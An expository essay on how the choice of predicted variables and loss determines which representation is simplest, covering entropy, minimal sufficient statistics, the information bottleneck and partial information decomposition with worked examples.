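# How the variables to be predicted decide which representation is simplest

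## Representations, categories and measures of simplicity

A representation is a way of recording a state of the world, by categories, variables or a code, from which someone makes predictions. According to an argument that recurs in statistics, philosophy and computer science, the simplest representation is the one that records the least while still allowing the needed predictions. On this view, which representation is simplest can change when the needed predictions change, so simplicity is not a property of the representation alone, though scientists and philosophers often speak as if it were.

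Suppose someone draws a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and can tell a receiver either whether it is low (1 to 4) or high (5 to 8), or whether it is odd or even. Either fact leaves four of the eight possibilities. The receiver then guesses the number, and the penalty is the square of the error. Without either fact, the best guess is 4.5 and the average penalty is 5.25. Davis (2021) calculates in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* that learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the average penalty only to 5, while learning whether it is low or high reduces it to 1.25.

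The ranking reverses when the task changes, even though the numbers stay the same. A lamp is off, and someone presses its switch as many times as the number. The receiver must predict whether the lamp will end up on. "Odd or even" determines the answer, while "low or high" leaves the receiver with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Another useful comparison fixes the accuracy and lets the length vary. A perfect answer about the lamp takes one yes-or-no fact, while a perfect answer about the size takes three.

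What if the receiver has to guess both, and still gets only one fact? Then it matters how bad each mistake is. Let a wrong guess about the lamp cost L, in the same units as the squared error. "Low or high" costs 1.25 + L/2 on average, because the guess about the lamp fails half the time. "Odd or even" costs 5 whatever L is. Of those two, the first is cheaper when L is below 7.5 and the second when L is above it. (At exactly 7.5 both cost 5, and an odder-looking sorting beats them. Putting 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one group and 4, 6, 7 and 8 in the other costs about 4.06, since it mostly separates small from large and mostly separates odd from even.)

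According to the thesis, the simplest representation depends on the predicted variables, meaning the quantities it must let its user predict, and on the loss. The loss measures how bad a wrong prediction is, and it may differ from one predicted variable to another.

Where the useful information sits in a record also depends on the variable to be predicted. In the numeral 4,716, the last digit is enough to show that the number is even, and the first digit and the length give its rough size. The usual test for divisibility by 3 requires adding all four digits (they make 18, so 3 does divide it). Decimal notation therefore keeps the information about evenness in one place, but not the information about divisibility by 3.

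### What a category does for its user

A category is a group of things that a representation puts under one label. The label is useful when it lets someone infer unseen features from observed ones.

Davis illustrates this with an imaginary factory that sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Each object has a score from 0 to 7 for how blue it is, another from 0 to 7 for how egg-shaped it is, and either contains vanadium or doesn't. A full table of how often each combination occurs has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries. But most objects are either "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and full of vanadium, or "rubes", which score low on both scales and contain none. Each kind makes up 48% of the objects, and a catch-all class takes the remaining 4%. Within each class the three features vary independently, so an engineer can replace the table with 57 numbers, which give the shares of the three classes and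 the feature frequencies within each.

Suppose the engineer has a black-and-white photograph of an object with an egg-shape score of 7. The object is a blegg with probability 0.96, so the engineer can infer that its blueness is almost certainly 5, 6 or 7. The category also gives a good guess about the object's vanadium, which is useful because the vanadium scanner is expensive to run. Averaged over all the objects, with vanadium counted as 1 or 0, learning the category reduces the squared error in predicting the three features from 13.63 to 1.38.

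This works because the features are correlated. If blueness, shape and vanadium varied independently across the whole belt, the word "blegg" would be shorthand for a list of properties and could not be used to infer one from another.

A common way to picture such regularities is a feature space, in which every feature is an axis and every object is a point. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, places a robin by its mass, volume, colour and DNA. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters close to one another, with eagles and falcons nearby and penguins and ostriches further out. A category such as "bird" corresponds to a region where points crowd together. It needs no strict definition, so it can include penguins, which don't fly but still lie far closer to robins than humans do.

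Somebody has to choose the axes of this picture and decide how much a step along each one counts. Yudkowsky, for instance, lays out the birds by a distance meant to match how similar they look to people. These choices can change which colours count as similar. On a scale of red, green and blue, pure blue is (0, 0, 5), a blue-green is (0, 3, 2) and pure red is (5, 0, 0). With all three axes counted equally, blue lies about 4.2 units from blue-green and 7.1 from red. But for someone who only has to predict how bright a thing looks through a green filter, only the middle number matters, so blue and red are both at 0 and blue-green is at 3. Choosing the axes and their scales amounts to choosing which variables to predict and setting the losses for errors in them.

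### Entropy, mutual information and description length

The compactness of a representation can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory. *Information Theory for Intelligent People* (DeDeo, 2017) introduces the bit through the game of twenty questions. In its example, a father thinks of a car half the time, a bird a quarter of the time and a tree a quarter of the time. His child's best strategy is to ask first whether it is a car. Half the games end after that question and the other half need one more, so the child asks 1.5 questions on average.

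Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the value of a variable, and a formula gives it without anyone having to work out the questions:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each value. For the father's choices, the sum is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. This exactly equals the average number of questions because the probabilities are all powers of one half. In general, the average number of yes-or-no questions can't be lower than the entropy, and the best list of questions comes within one question of it.

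Entropy is always the entropy of some variable, so it depends on which variable is to be predicted. The number drawn from 1 to 8 has an entropy of 3 bits, while the final state of the lamp has an entropy of 1 bit. A complete record of the draw therefore takes three times as much storage as a record of the lamp's final state.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in recording another:

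I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. In DeDeo's example, the top card of a shuffled pack has an entropy of about 5.7 bits. Once a player knows the suit, 13 equally likely cards remain and the entropy falls to about 3.7 bits, so the suit and the card share 2 bits of mutual information. Knowing Y reduces the entropy of X by the same amount, on average, as knowing X reduces the entropy of Y.

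In the example of the eight numbers, "odd or even" and "low or high" each share exactly 1 bit with the number itself, but "odd or even" shares 1 bit with the lamp and "low or high" shares none. Mutual information therefore distinguishes the two sortings when the lamp is the target. It can't explain why "low or high" is so much better for guessing size, because under the formula a guess of 5 when the answer is 6 counts as no better than a guess of 1. The formula also leaves out how much an outcome matters to anyone. DeDeo notes that a jury with an 80% chance of convicting has the same entropy as one with an 80% chance of acquitting, though the difference matters greatly to the prisoner. This is why the thesis needs its second part, that the loss has to come from outside the probabilities.

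The remaining measure is description length, the number of symbols needed to write something down in a given code or language. A good code gives short descriptions to common things. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) imagines a woman who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most are starlings, she can name the species only for the other birds. A code that suits one source can be wasteful for another. If the child's mother thinks of a tree half the time and a car a quarter of the time, and the child asks the same questions that worked on the father, it takes 1.75 questions on average instead of 1.5.

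Entropy is an average over all possible outcomes. Description length can also apply to a single text or file, in which case computer scientists usually define it as the length of the shortest program that prints the file. The program has to include everything it needs for unpacking. Otherwise anyone could "compress" an encyclopaedia to nothing by putting the whole text in the unpacking software.

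### Relative to what?

"Simplicity is relative" can mean at least three things, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

Simplicity depends on the language of description, but this matters little for long files. If a short program in one programming language produces a file, a user of a second language can write a translator for the first and put the same program after it. The translator has a fixed length, so the two description lengths differ by at most a constant, which Demski points out becomes insignificant as the data grow. For something as small as a single category, the constant can outweigh everything else.

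The philosopher David Lewis considered ranking properties by the length of their definitions in terms of fundamental physics, which would make one language the standard for simplicity. *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws*, a post on a philosophy blog, calls this "a terrible idea" and gives a strong counterexample. Redness has an enormously long definition in terms of charges and masses. A contrived property that combines negative charge, a mass of one kilogram and the absence of positive charges within ten metres has a short definition, but nobody has any use for that property. Choosing one language therefore settles how long each description is, but not whether the short ones are useful.

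The second meaning is the thesis itself, that simplicity depends on the predicted variables and their losses. Renaming the eight numbers shows how this differs from dependence on language. If we rename 1, 3, 5 and 7 "one" to "four", and 2, 4, 6 and 8 "five" to "eight", then "odd" becomes the neat phrase "one to four", and the old low half becomes the untidy list "one, two, five, six". But anyone predicting the lamp still has to separate the same four draws from the other four.

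Real categories also depend on what people want to predict. Davis observes that people group cyanide and hemlock together as poisons because they want to predict what will make a human ill. A chemist with no interest in human bodies would have little reason to group them. Theobromine, a compound in chocolate, is harmless to people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog, so a vet needs a different list of poisons.

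Soto (2024) argues in *Why does generalization work* that it is circular to call a variable natural because it helps to predict many others. Air pressure seems natural to track because it is tied to temperature and to whether a person in the room can survive, but this assumes that someone is already tracking temperature and survival. The exact positions of the molecules, taken alone, give no reason to prefer pressure to any other way of grouping them.

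On the third reading, simplicity or correctness depends on the user's wishes, so anyone may draw a category wherever they like. This doesn't follow from the second reading, because users can choose what to predict but not how well a category predicts it. If a vet classes chocolate as "harmless" because the word is pleasant, dogs will die, and the vet can learn from the deaths that the category was a bad one. Davis grants that how a word should be defined depends on what its user wants, but this is "not the same as defining words any way you want". Users may also have wishes about the label itself that have nothing to do with prediction. In the imaginary factory, the supplier gets $2 for every object labelled a blegg and $1 for every rube, so an engineer with a stake in the supplier would like the label "blegg" to cover more objects, whether or not that helps predict vanadium.

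### Where the idea appears

Statisticians have long used a version of this idea. A sufficient statistic is a summary of a sample that keeps all the sample's information about an unknown quantity. If someone wants to estimate how biased a coin is from a hundred tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the tosses can be ignored. The order does matter to someone who suspects that the tosser swapped coins halfway through.

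The same point arises in signal compression. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses recorded speech as an example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave and preserves the words, but it is of little use for identifying the speaker. The paper says that extracting the relevant part of a signal is "not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance". In the older theory of lossy compression, an engineer had to supply that definition beforehand as a distortion function, a table of how bad each error is. Tishby and colleagues instead choose a second variable and look for the shortest code that still predicts it.

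The best-known case in the philosophy of induction is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which looks contrived only to people who already use the words "green" and "blue". Nearly all philosophers who write about scientific theories give simplicity some role, but, as *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* remarks, they mean quite different things by it. Some, for example, measure it by counting axioms. Psychologists approach the subject through ordinary words. Many everyday categories have clear central cases but no sharp boundary. The central kind of mother conceives, bears and raises a child, while genetic, surrogate and adoptive mothers each do only some of these things.

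The most recent discussion has been largely on internet forums, among researchers who want to know whether different minds, human or artificial, will form the same concepts. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, describes a theory by Sam Eisenstat that measures the relevance of stored information against a starting set of questions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different latent variables, which are not in the data but which each agent posits to organise the data. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are a function of the other's. They assume from the start that the agents agree about what to predict.

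## The smallest representation that supports a set of predictions

When predictions have to be exactly right, one rule gives the smallest representation. Put two states of the world under the same label if every predicted variable has the same value on both, and under different labels otherwise. In symbols, with h standing for a predicted variable:

x ~ x′ if and only if h(x) = h(x′) for every h

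A representation that always gives the same state the same label defines a partition of the states, grouping those that share a label. A partition is sufficient if a state's label determines every predicted variable. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other's groups. The central result is that the rule gives the coarsest sufficient partition, which every other sufficient partition refines.

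The rule's partition is sufficient because each predicted variable has only one value within each group. Suppose another sufficient partition puts states x and x′ in the same group. Predictions based only on the group label must be the same for both states. Because the partition is sufficient, those predictions are always right, so every predicted variable has the same value on x and x′, and the rule puts them in the same group too. Each group of the other partition therefore lies within a single group of the rule's partition.

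The rule's partition also has the lowest entropy of any sufficient partition. Its label is a function of the label under any other sufficient partition, and a function of a variable never has higher entropy than the variable itself.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, prove the result in this form as part of a theory of how machine-learning models reuse representations, but the idea is much older, and *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) describes the underlying property as standard. Statisticians call such a representation a minimal sufficient statistic. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, trace the concept to work by Lehmann and Scheffé in 1950 and by Dynkin in 1951. A sufficient statistic is minimal if any further processing that can't be undone would lose information about the target. For a hundred tosses of a biased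 coin, the numbers of heads in the first fifty and the last fifty are together sufficient but not minimal, because they can be replaced by their total without losing information about the coin's bias.

### A number from 0 to 7

Suppose the state is a whole number from 0 to 7, with each value equally likely. The table gives the coarsest sufficient partition for several choices of variables to predict.

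| Predicted variables | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | {0, 2, 4, 6}, {1, 3, 5, 7} | 1 bit |
| Whether it is at least four | {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6, 7} | 1 bit |
| Both of the above | {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 6}, {5, 7} | 2 bits |
| Remainder on division by 3 | {0, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5} | about 1.56 bits |
| That remainder, and odd or even | {0, 6}, {1, 7}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 2.5 bits |
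| The number itself | each number alone | 3 bits |

The remainder on division by 3 splits the numbers into unequal groups, two with probability 3/8 and one with probability 1/4. Its entropy is 2 × (3/8) × log₂(8/3) + (1/4) × 2, or about 1.56 bits. If we also want to predict whether the number is odd or even, there are two groups of probability 1/4, which contribute 0.5 bits each, and four groups of probability 1/8, which contribute 0.375 bits each, for a total of 2.5 bits.

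Two variables can take fewer bits to store together than separately. "Odd or even" and "at least four" are independent, so together they need exactly 1 + 1 bits. The remainder and "odd or even" take 2.56 bits stored separately, but only 2.5 together. The difference of about 0.06 bits is their mutual information. Two of the three numbers that leave no remainder are even, so knowing the remainder helps slightly in predicting whether the number is odd or even.

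There are 4,140 ways to sort eight numbers into groups, and 225 of them are sufficient for "odd or even". Each of the 225 either keeps the two groups in the first row of the table or divides them further. Only 16 are sufficient for "odd or even" and "at least four" together.

Adding a predicted variable either refines the partition or leaves it unchanged, because two states that agree on every variable in the longer list also agree on every variable in the shorter one. For example, if the variables already include whether the number is odd and whether it is at least four, adding whether it is both leaves the partition unchanged. Adding the remainder on division by 3 to those two variables puts all eight numbers in separate groups. After that, no further variable that depends only on the number can change the partition.

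Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, apply this to stored business data that software agents will query later. Each query divides the possible states of the data into groups, and the partition that respects all of those divisions determines the minimum entropy of the stored record. They also warn that a record with enough bits may not keep the right information. For example, with the eight numbers, the remainder on division by 4 takes 2 bits, the same as the third row of the table, but it groups 0 with 4 and 1 with 5, so it can't be used to tell whether the number is at least four.

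If a record merges two values that a prediction needs to distinguish, no later step can separate them. For example, if a record puts 6 and 7 under one label and keeps all other values separate, a reader who has to say "odd" or "even" must give the same answer for both. Whatever method they use, they will be wrong in at least one draw out of eight on average.

### Uncertain outcomes

So far the state has fixed the value of every predicted variable, but usually it only changes the probabilities of different values. For this case, *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) groups inputs together when they give the same probability distribution over outcomes. This partition predicts the outcome as well as any other, and it has the lowest entropy of those that predict equally well.

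Suppose someone presses a faulty lamp switch as many times as the number drawn. The lamp ends up on with probability 0.9 after an odd number of presses and 0.1 after an even number, except that seven presses overheat the switch and lower the probability to 0.6. The rule then needs three groups, {0, 2, 4, 6}, {1, 3, 5} and {7}, with an entropy of about 1.41 bits.

Shalizi and Crutchfield first require the best possible prediction and then look for the smallest record that achieves it. The order matters because in the smallest possible record, every state has the same label, which does not help predict anything.

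They also point out that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had reached essentially the same construction, which he called the statistical relevance basis, while trying to explain causation. As far as they could find, nobody had proved that it was the most compact choice or noticed its connection to sufficient statistics. A philosopher of science and two physicists arrived at the same partition separately, which is some evidence that it is a natural object, though all of them started from a given outcome to predict.

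### How the loss changes the partition

How many groups a bettor needs depends on the bet. If the bettor only has to guess whether the faulty lamp will be on, and every wrong guess carries the same penalty, two groups are enough, because the best guess is "on" after 7 presses, just as it is after 1, 3 or 5. A bookmaker who has to quote odds needs all three groups, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 require different odds.

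*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) generalizes this. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if someone who sees only the representation can always choose an action with the lowest expected loss. When each state has exactly one best action, the smallest such representation groups states that have the same best action. The proof is the earlier one with "best action" in place of "value of the predicted variable".

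The information that a record of the world must contain depends on the loss used to score predictions. If the loss penalises all wrong classes equally, the record must identify the most likely class. Under squared error, it must give the average outcome. Under log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, it must give the probability of every class.

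Sevetlidis describes a case with ten equally likely states. Five make an outcome likely, with probabilities from 0.55 to 0.95, and the other five have the complementary probabilities, from 0.45 down to 0.05. To name the likelier outcome, a forecaster needs to know only which set of five the state belongs to, which takes 1 bit. Giving the probability requires distinguishing all ten states, which takes about 3.32 bits. With either representation, the forecaster names the correct outcome three times in four, but the average log loss is 0.562 with the 1-bit representation and 0.504 with the 3.32-bit one.

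A third record in the same test adds an irrelevant label with seven values, which makes 70 groups. In principle it predicts as well as the ten-group record. In practice it did slightly worse after 10,000 training examples, because the same examples were spread over seven times as many groups. So an oversized record can make predictions worse even when storage is unlimited.

Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy signals produced by the same ten states. To find out what each network had kept, he trained a second classifier, called a probe, to identify the exact state from the network's internal representation. The probe was correct 21% of the time for a network with a narrow internal layer trained only to name the class, and 48% of the time for a narrow network trained to give probabilities. For a wider network trained only to name the class, it was correct 37% of the time, although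 that task did not require the extra detail.

He found a similar pattern with photographs of 277 species in 40 biological families. A probe could still name the species from networks trained only to name the family, with 42.9% accuracy when the internal layer held 512 numbers and 31.5% when it held 64. Training on species raised this to 54.2% for the larger layer. All of these networks started from one already trained on a general collection of photographs, from which a probe could name the species with 46.2% accuracy. The family network with the larger layer had probably kept most of the species information it started with, and nothing in its new task penalised keeping it. A low score also doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a simple probe may be unable to read it.

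When actions tie for best, there may be no single coarsest partition. Suppose drugs A and B work equally well for one patient, B and C for a second, and A and C for a third. A doctor can record any two of these patients under one label, since some drug is best for both, but can't do so for all three. There are therefore three equally small records, none of which refines another. Sevetlidis handles ties by requiring only that the members of each group have at least one best action in common. This is the right test for sufficiency, but it no longer picks out a unique partition.

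### Giving up some accuracy

Exact sufficiency can be expensive. In the faulty-lamp example, the separate label for 7 is there to improve the forecast for one draw in eight. The information bottleneck, the method of Tishby and colleagues for finding a short code that still predicts a second variable, puts a price on such details. Write X for the state, Y for the predicted variable and T for the record. The method looks for the record that makes this quantity as small as possible:

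I(T;X) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much information the record keeps about the state. When the same state always gets the same label, this term equals the entropy of the record. The second term measures how much information the record gives about the predicted variable, and β sets its weight relative to the first. At β = 0 the best record puts everything under one label, and as β grows the best record keeps finer detail. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe the tradeoff as giving up 1/β bits of prediction for each bit saved in the record, and argue that as β goes to infinity the method should return their partition.

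With the faulty lamp, a record that only distinguishes odd from even takes 1 bit and provides about 0.43 bits of information about the lamp. Giving 7 its own label adds about 0.41 bits to the record but less than 0.04 bits of information about the lamp. The finer record scores better than the odd/even one only if β is above about 11.

The method also allows records with an element of chance, in which a state gets one label on some occasions and another label on others. Tishby and colleagues show that the best record obeys

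p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D(x,t))

where D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecasts of Y, one made from the state x and the other from the label t. This divergence is the average number of extra bits someone needs to record Y when using a code designed for the wrong forecast. Grouping 7 with the other odd numbers gives a shared forecast of 0.825 that the lamp will be on. That costs about 0.20 extra bits whenever the number is 7, and only 0.03 when it is 1, 3 or 5. These penalties follow from the choice of Y and the probabilities.

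Someone still has to choose Y and β. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the particular value of β ad hoc, along with the use of any fixed rate for trading predictive information against compression. They think the method is better suited to practical compression than to studying how a natural process works, where discarding predictive information is harder to justify.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that when the state completely determines the predicted variable, changing the exchange rate β does not trace out the range of compromises between short records and accurate ones. Suppose the task is to predict whether a number from 0 to 7 is odd. Recording nothing scores 0, recording "odd or even" scores 1 − β, and recording the whole number scores 3 − β, where lower is better. The best choice is to record nothing if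 β is below 1 and to record "odd or even" if β is above 1. At β = 1, all records that contain no information beyond whether the number is odd are tied.

Even fixing the budget at half a bit gives little guidance, because a record that gives the exact answer at random half the time, and is otherwise blank, does as well as any other record of that length. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that a good score on the bottleneck doesn't by itself make a representation interesting or useful. This affects the many classification tasks in which each input is assumed to have one correct class. Continuous quantities cause another difficulty. The mutual information between such a quantity and a smooth function of it is infinite, so Cvitkovic and Koliander warn that minimising the bottleneck formula for continuous inputs has no formal connection to finding a minimal sufficient statistic.

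### The costs of computing and measuring

A short record can take a lot of work to obtain. Recording whether a stadium holds an odd or even number of people takes one bit, but getting that bit means counting everybody. Recording whether the stadium is more than half full also takes one bit, and a glance is usually enough to get it.

Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, include such costs in their proposal, which they call state space compression. A scientist begins with a detailed system that changes over time and names an observable of interest, which plays the part of the predicted variable. The scientist also specifies how bad each error is and how much predictions for different future times matter. What remains is to choose a compressed description and three procedures to go with it, one for getting the description from the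 detailed state, one for running it forward in time, and one for reading off the prediction. The best choice makes this sum as small as possible:

K = κ × (cost of computing and measuring) + α × (average error)

The weights κ and α set the trade-off between the simplicity of the representation and the accuracy of its predictions, much as β does in the information bottleneck. But here the scientist can choose how heavily to penalize each error, so a small error can count for less than a large one.

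One example from Wolpert and colleagues is a flock of N birds. A full description takes 6N numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. If the scientist only wants to predict where the centre of the flock will be, 15 numbers might be enough, giving the centre, the total momentum and the rough shape. This is a thought experiment, and they assume that the later values of those 15 numbers can be computed accurately from the present ones. The example shows why the observable alone may not be enough. The centre's future position can't be predicted from its present position alone, so the description has to include whatever else is needed to update it.

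Predicting a variable's future values as well as its current one can take more bits. Suppose a number from 0 to 7 goes up by one at each tick of a clock, returning to 0 after 7. It alternates between odd and even, so 1 bit is enough to predict which it will be at every future tick. One bit is also enough to record whether the number is at least four now. But predicting whether it is at least four both now and after each of the next three ticks requires knowing the exact number, which takes 3 bits. For example, a number starting at 0 stays below four throughout, while one starting at 1 reaches four on the third tick and one starting at 2 reaches it on the second.

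Sometimes the best description doesn't include the predicted variables. Wolpert and colleagues imagine a cylinder of gas with a sliding partition that starts moving at an unknown time and then moves at a fixed rate. The scientist knows the initial temperatures and pressures on both sides and wants to predict their later values. The partition's position is then a perfect description, and this one number replaces the positions and velocities of all the molecules.

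Familiar categories such as firms may not be the best variables for predicting how an economy behaves. A model that tracks each firm might predict national output well, or it might do worse than one whose variables combine people from several firms. According to Wolpert and colleagues, finding the better description would reveal a great deal about what drives the economy.

They also use the scheme to measure complexity, by comparing the lowest achievable K with the K of the uncompressed system. By this measure, the same system can be complex for one observable and simple for another. Pure noise, which changes unpredictably at every step, counts as simple even for a scientist who wants to predict all of it. No description predicts it, so the scientist may as well use a trivial one.

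Finding the optimal description is often impractical and sometimes impossible for any computer, so Wolpert and colleagues suggest fixing a small space of descriptions in advance and searching only within it. They also do not offer a universal measure of how much computation a description requires. The number of variables is often used as a proxy, but a description with a few more variables can be quicker to run if each variable depends on only a few others.

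### How to write the label down

The coarsest sufficient partition determines which states a record has to distinguish, but not how the record should divide that information among its parts. Sevetlidis notes that two minimal representations can use different coordinates and still contain the same information.

Predicting "odd or even" and "at least four" requires four groups, which a clerk could label with the binary codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 24 ways to assign the codes. In 8 of them, one digit gives "odd or even" and the other gives "at least four". In the other 16, one digit gives one of the two answers, and a reader needs both digits to work out the other. For instance, the clerk could use the first digit for "odd" and make the second digit 1 when exactly one of "odd" and "at least four" is true. Neither digit alone then gives any clue to whether the number is at least four. Information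 that variables give only together is called synergy.

All 24 records take 2 bits and separate the same states, so they can't be ranked by their partition or its entropy. They can still differ in how accurately a limited reader can use them. Meng and colleagues consider a reader who can only compare a sum of the digits, with fixed weights, to a threshold. This reader makes no mistakes when a single digit gives the answer directly, but gets at least a quarter of the cases wrong when the answer depends on whether two digits differ.

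## Synergy, and the case of green and grue

There are exactly three ways to split the clerk's four groups into two pairs: by whether the number is odd, by whether it is at least four, and by whether exactly one of those is true. Each of the clerk's codes uses the answers to two of these questions as its digits, so the answer to the third is synergistic. Which answer is synergistic depends on the clerk's choice of digits, not on the numbers themselves.

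### Dividing information between two sources

The usual tool for describing such cases is partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). It divides up the information that several variables, the sources, give about a predicted variable, the target. With two sources, there are four amounts. Redundancy is the information that either source gives on its own. Two amounts are unique information, one for each source, which the other source lacks. Synergy is the information that the sources give only together.

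*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between synergy and redundancy with a message sent in two letters. The message is synergistic if one letter contains it in cipher and the other explains how to decrypt it, and redundant if both letters contain it in plain words.

Write R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the two unique amounts, and S for synergy. For sources X₁ and X₂ and target Y,

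I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

We can calculate the left-hand sides with ordinary information theory, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives only the difference S − R. Researchers used this difference for decades to measure interaction, but Williams and Beer show that it can mislead. In one of their examples, the sources give half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, so the difference is zero, as it would be if there were neither.

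A and B are the results of two fair coin tosses, with heads recorded as 0 and tails as 1. The target is C = A xor B ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when the results differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | C = A xor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether A is 0 or 1, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A alone gives 0 bits about C. B alone also gives 0 bits, but A and B together give 1 bit. The four amounts can be found without defining redundancy, as long as none of them can be negative. The first two equations then force R, U₁ and U₂ to be zero, so S must be 1 bit.

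Suppose the record-keeper now writes down A and C instead of A and B. This loses no information, because B = A xor C. Anyone who wants the old target, C, can now read it from one column. But anyone who wants B has to combine both entries, because A and C each give 0 bits about B on their own but 1 bit together. B has become synergistic only because the record-keeper copies out a different pair of columns. The coins and the table's four rows are the same as before.

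The amount of synergy also depends on the target, even with the same sources. With A and B as sources, there is 1 bit of synergy about C and none about A. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) defines synergy as a property of a set of variables that cooperate to predict a single target, such as genes that predict a trait. The same genes may have a different amount of synergy for a different trait.

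Synergy can also change when the target and a source swap roles, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in the left locker, in the right locker or in neither, and each locker has a lamp that lights when the parcel is inside. If the parcel's location is the target and the lamps are the sources, the case has the same structure as an example from Williams and Beer, and their measure gives one third of a bit of synergy. If the left lamp is the target and the sources are the location and the right lamp, there is no synergy, because the location alone determines whether the left lamp is lit.

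### Do two independent coins share anything?

Most cases need a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use. They disagree even when the target is simply a copy of both coins. Each coin gives 1 bit about the pair, and the two together give 2 bits. The equations require the synergy S to equal the redundancy R, but R could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome of the target, averaged over outcomes. Here each coin gives 1 bit about every outcome, so their measure finds 1 bit of redundancy between independent coins. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this measure doesn't properly capture redundancy. The coins give the same amount of information, but about different halves of the target. The paper's proposed remedy, the identity property,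 requires two sources' redundancy about a copy of themselves to equal their mutual information, which is zero for independent coins.

A third approach counts the possibilities that both sources rule out. If both coins land heads, each coin separately rules out "both tails". Removing that state raises the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

| How redundancy is measured | Redundancy | Unique to each coin | Synergy |
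|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest amount from any source | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any measure with the identity property | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Possibilities that both sources rule out | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus among them. They trace much of the disagreement to two ways of looking at this target. Viewed as a pair, it seems to divide neatly between the coins. But if its four values are renamed "north", "south", "east" and "west", there is no first or second part to assign to either coin. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) still lists the identity property among the tests researchers use to choose a measure.

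Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no measure of redundancy can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: mutual information is never negative, it doesn't change when someone relabels the values of a variable, and it obeys a chain rule. For redundancy, the chain rule would mean that the redundancy about a pair of variables is the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

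Their proof uses the two coins as sources and the pair (A, C) as the target. If A is taken first, the coins share no information about it, because coin B gives none. Once A is known, coin A adds nothing about C, so the coins again share nothing and the total is 0. If C is taken first, the coins share no information about it, because neither alone gives any. Once C is known, either coin is enough to work out A, so they share 1 bit and the total is 1. The target is the same pair in both orders, but the totals differ, so the three properties can't all hold together, although any two of them can.

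Matthias and colleagues think that indifference to relabelling is the hardest of the three to give up, since nobody's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Liardi and colleagues are more willing to relax it, and cite an earlier proposal by Chicharro to do so. Even with this property, a measure of synergy can still depend on the choice of variables, because the property only covers renaming the values of A, B or the target separately. Replacing B with A xor B mixes two sources, so the property does not require the measure to give the same answer afterwards.

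Trying to avoid the choice by keeping all three columns as sources, with the whole row of the table as the target, can lead to a contradiction. Each column gives 1 bit about the row, but the row contains only 2 bits, so if no amounts are negative, at least two of the columns must share some information about the row. Yet any two columns are independent of each other. Matthias and colleagues show that the shared information must then be zero, if independent sources share nothing about a copy of themselves and relabelling the target makes no difference.

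### Ruthenis's synergy without a target

If synergy always needed a target, it could hardly be a feature of a system by itself. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, offers a definition that uses no outside target. It is part of a plan for programs that would organise raw data into a hierarchy of concepts. Start with variables X₁ to Xₙ, and look for a variable s that

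- gives as much information as possible about all of them taken together, and
- gives no information about any group that leaves out at least one of them.

For two fair coins A and B, s is their exclusive or, C. The definition determines C from A and B, so nobody had to specify C in advance.

Quax, Har-Shemesh and Sloot (2016), in *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables*, had proposed a similar but looser condition, under which a synergistic variable gives no information about any single member of the set. Variables that meet this condition can stop being synergistic when combined. For three fair coins A, B and D, neither "B xor D" nor "A xor B xor D" gives any information about any one coin, but together they determine A. Quax and colleagues therefore have to separate such variables before adding up their information.

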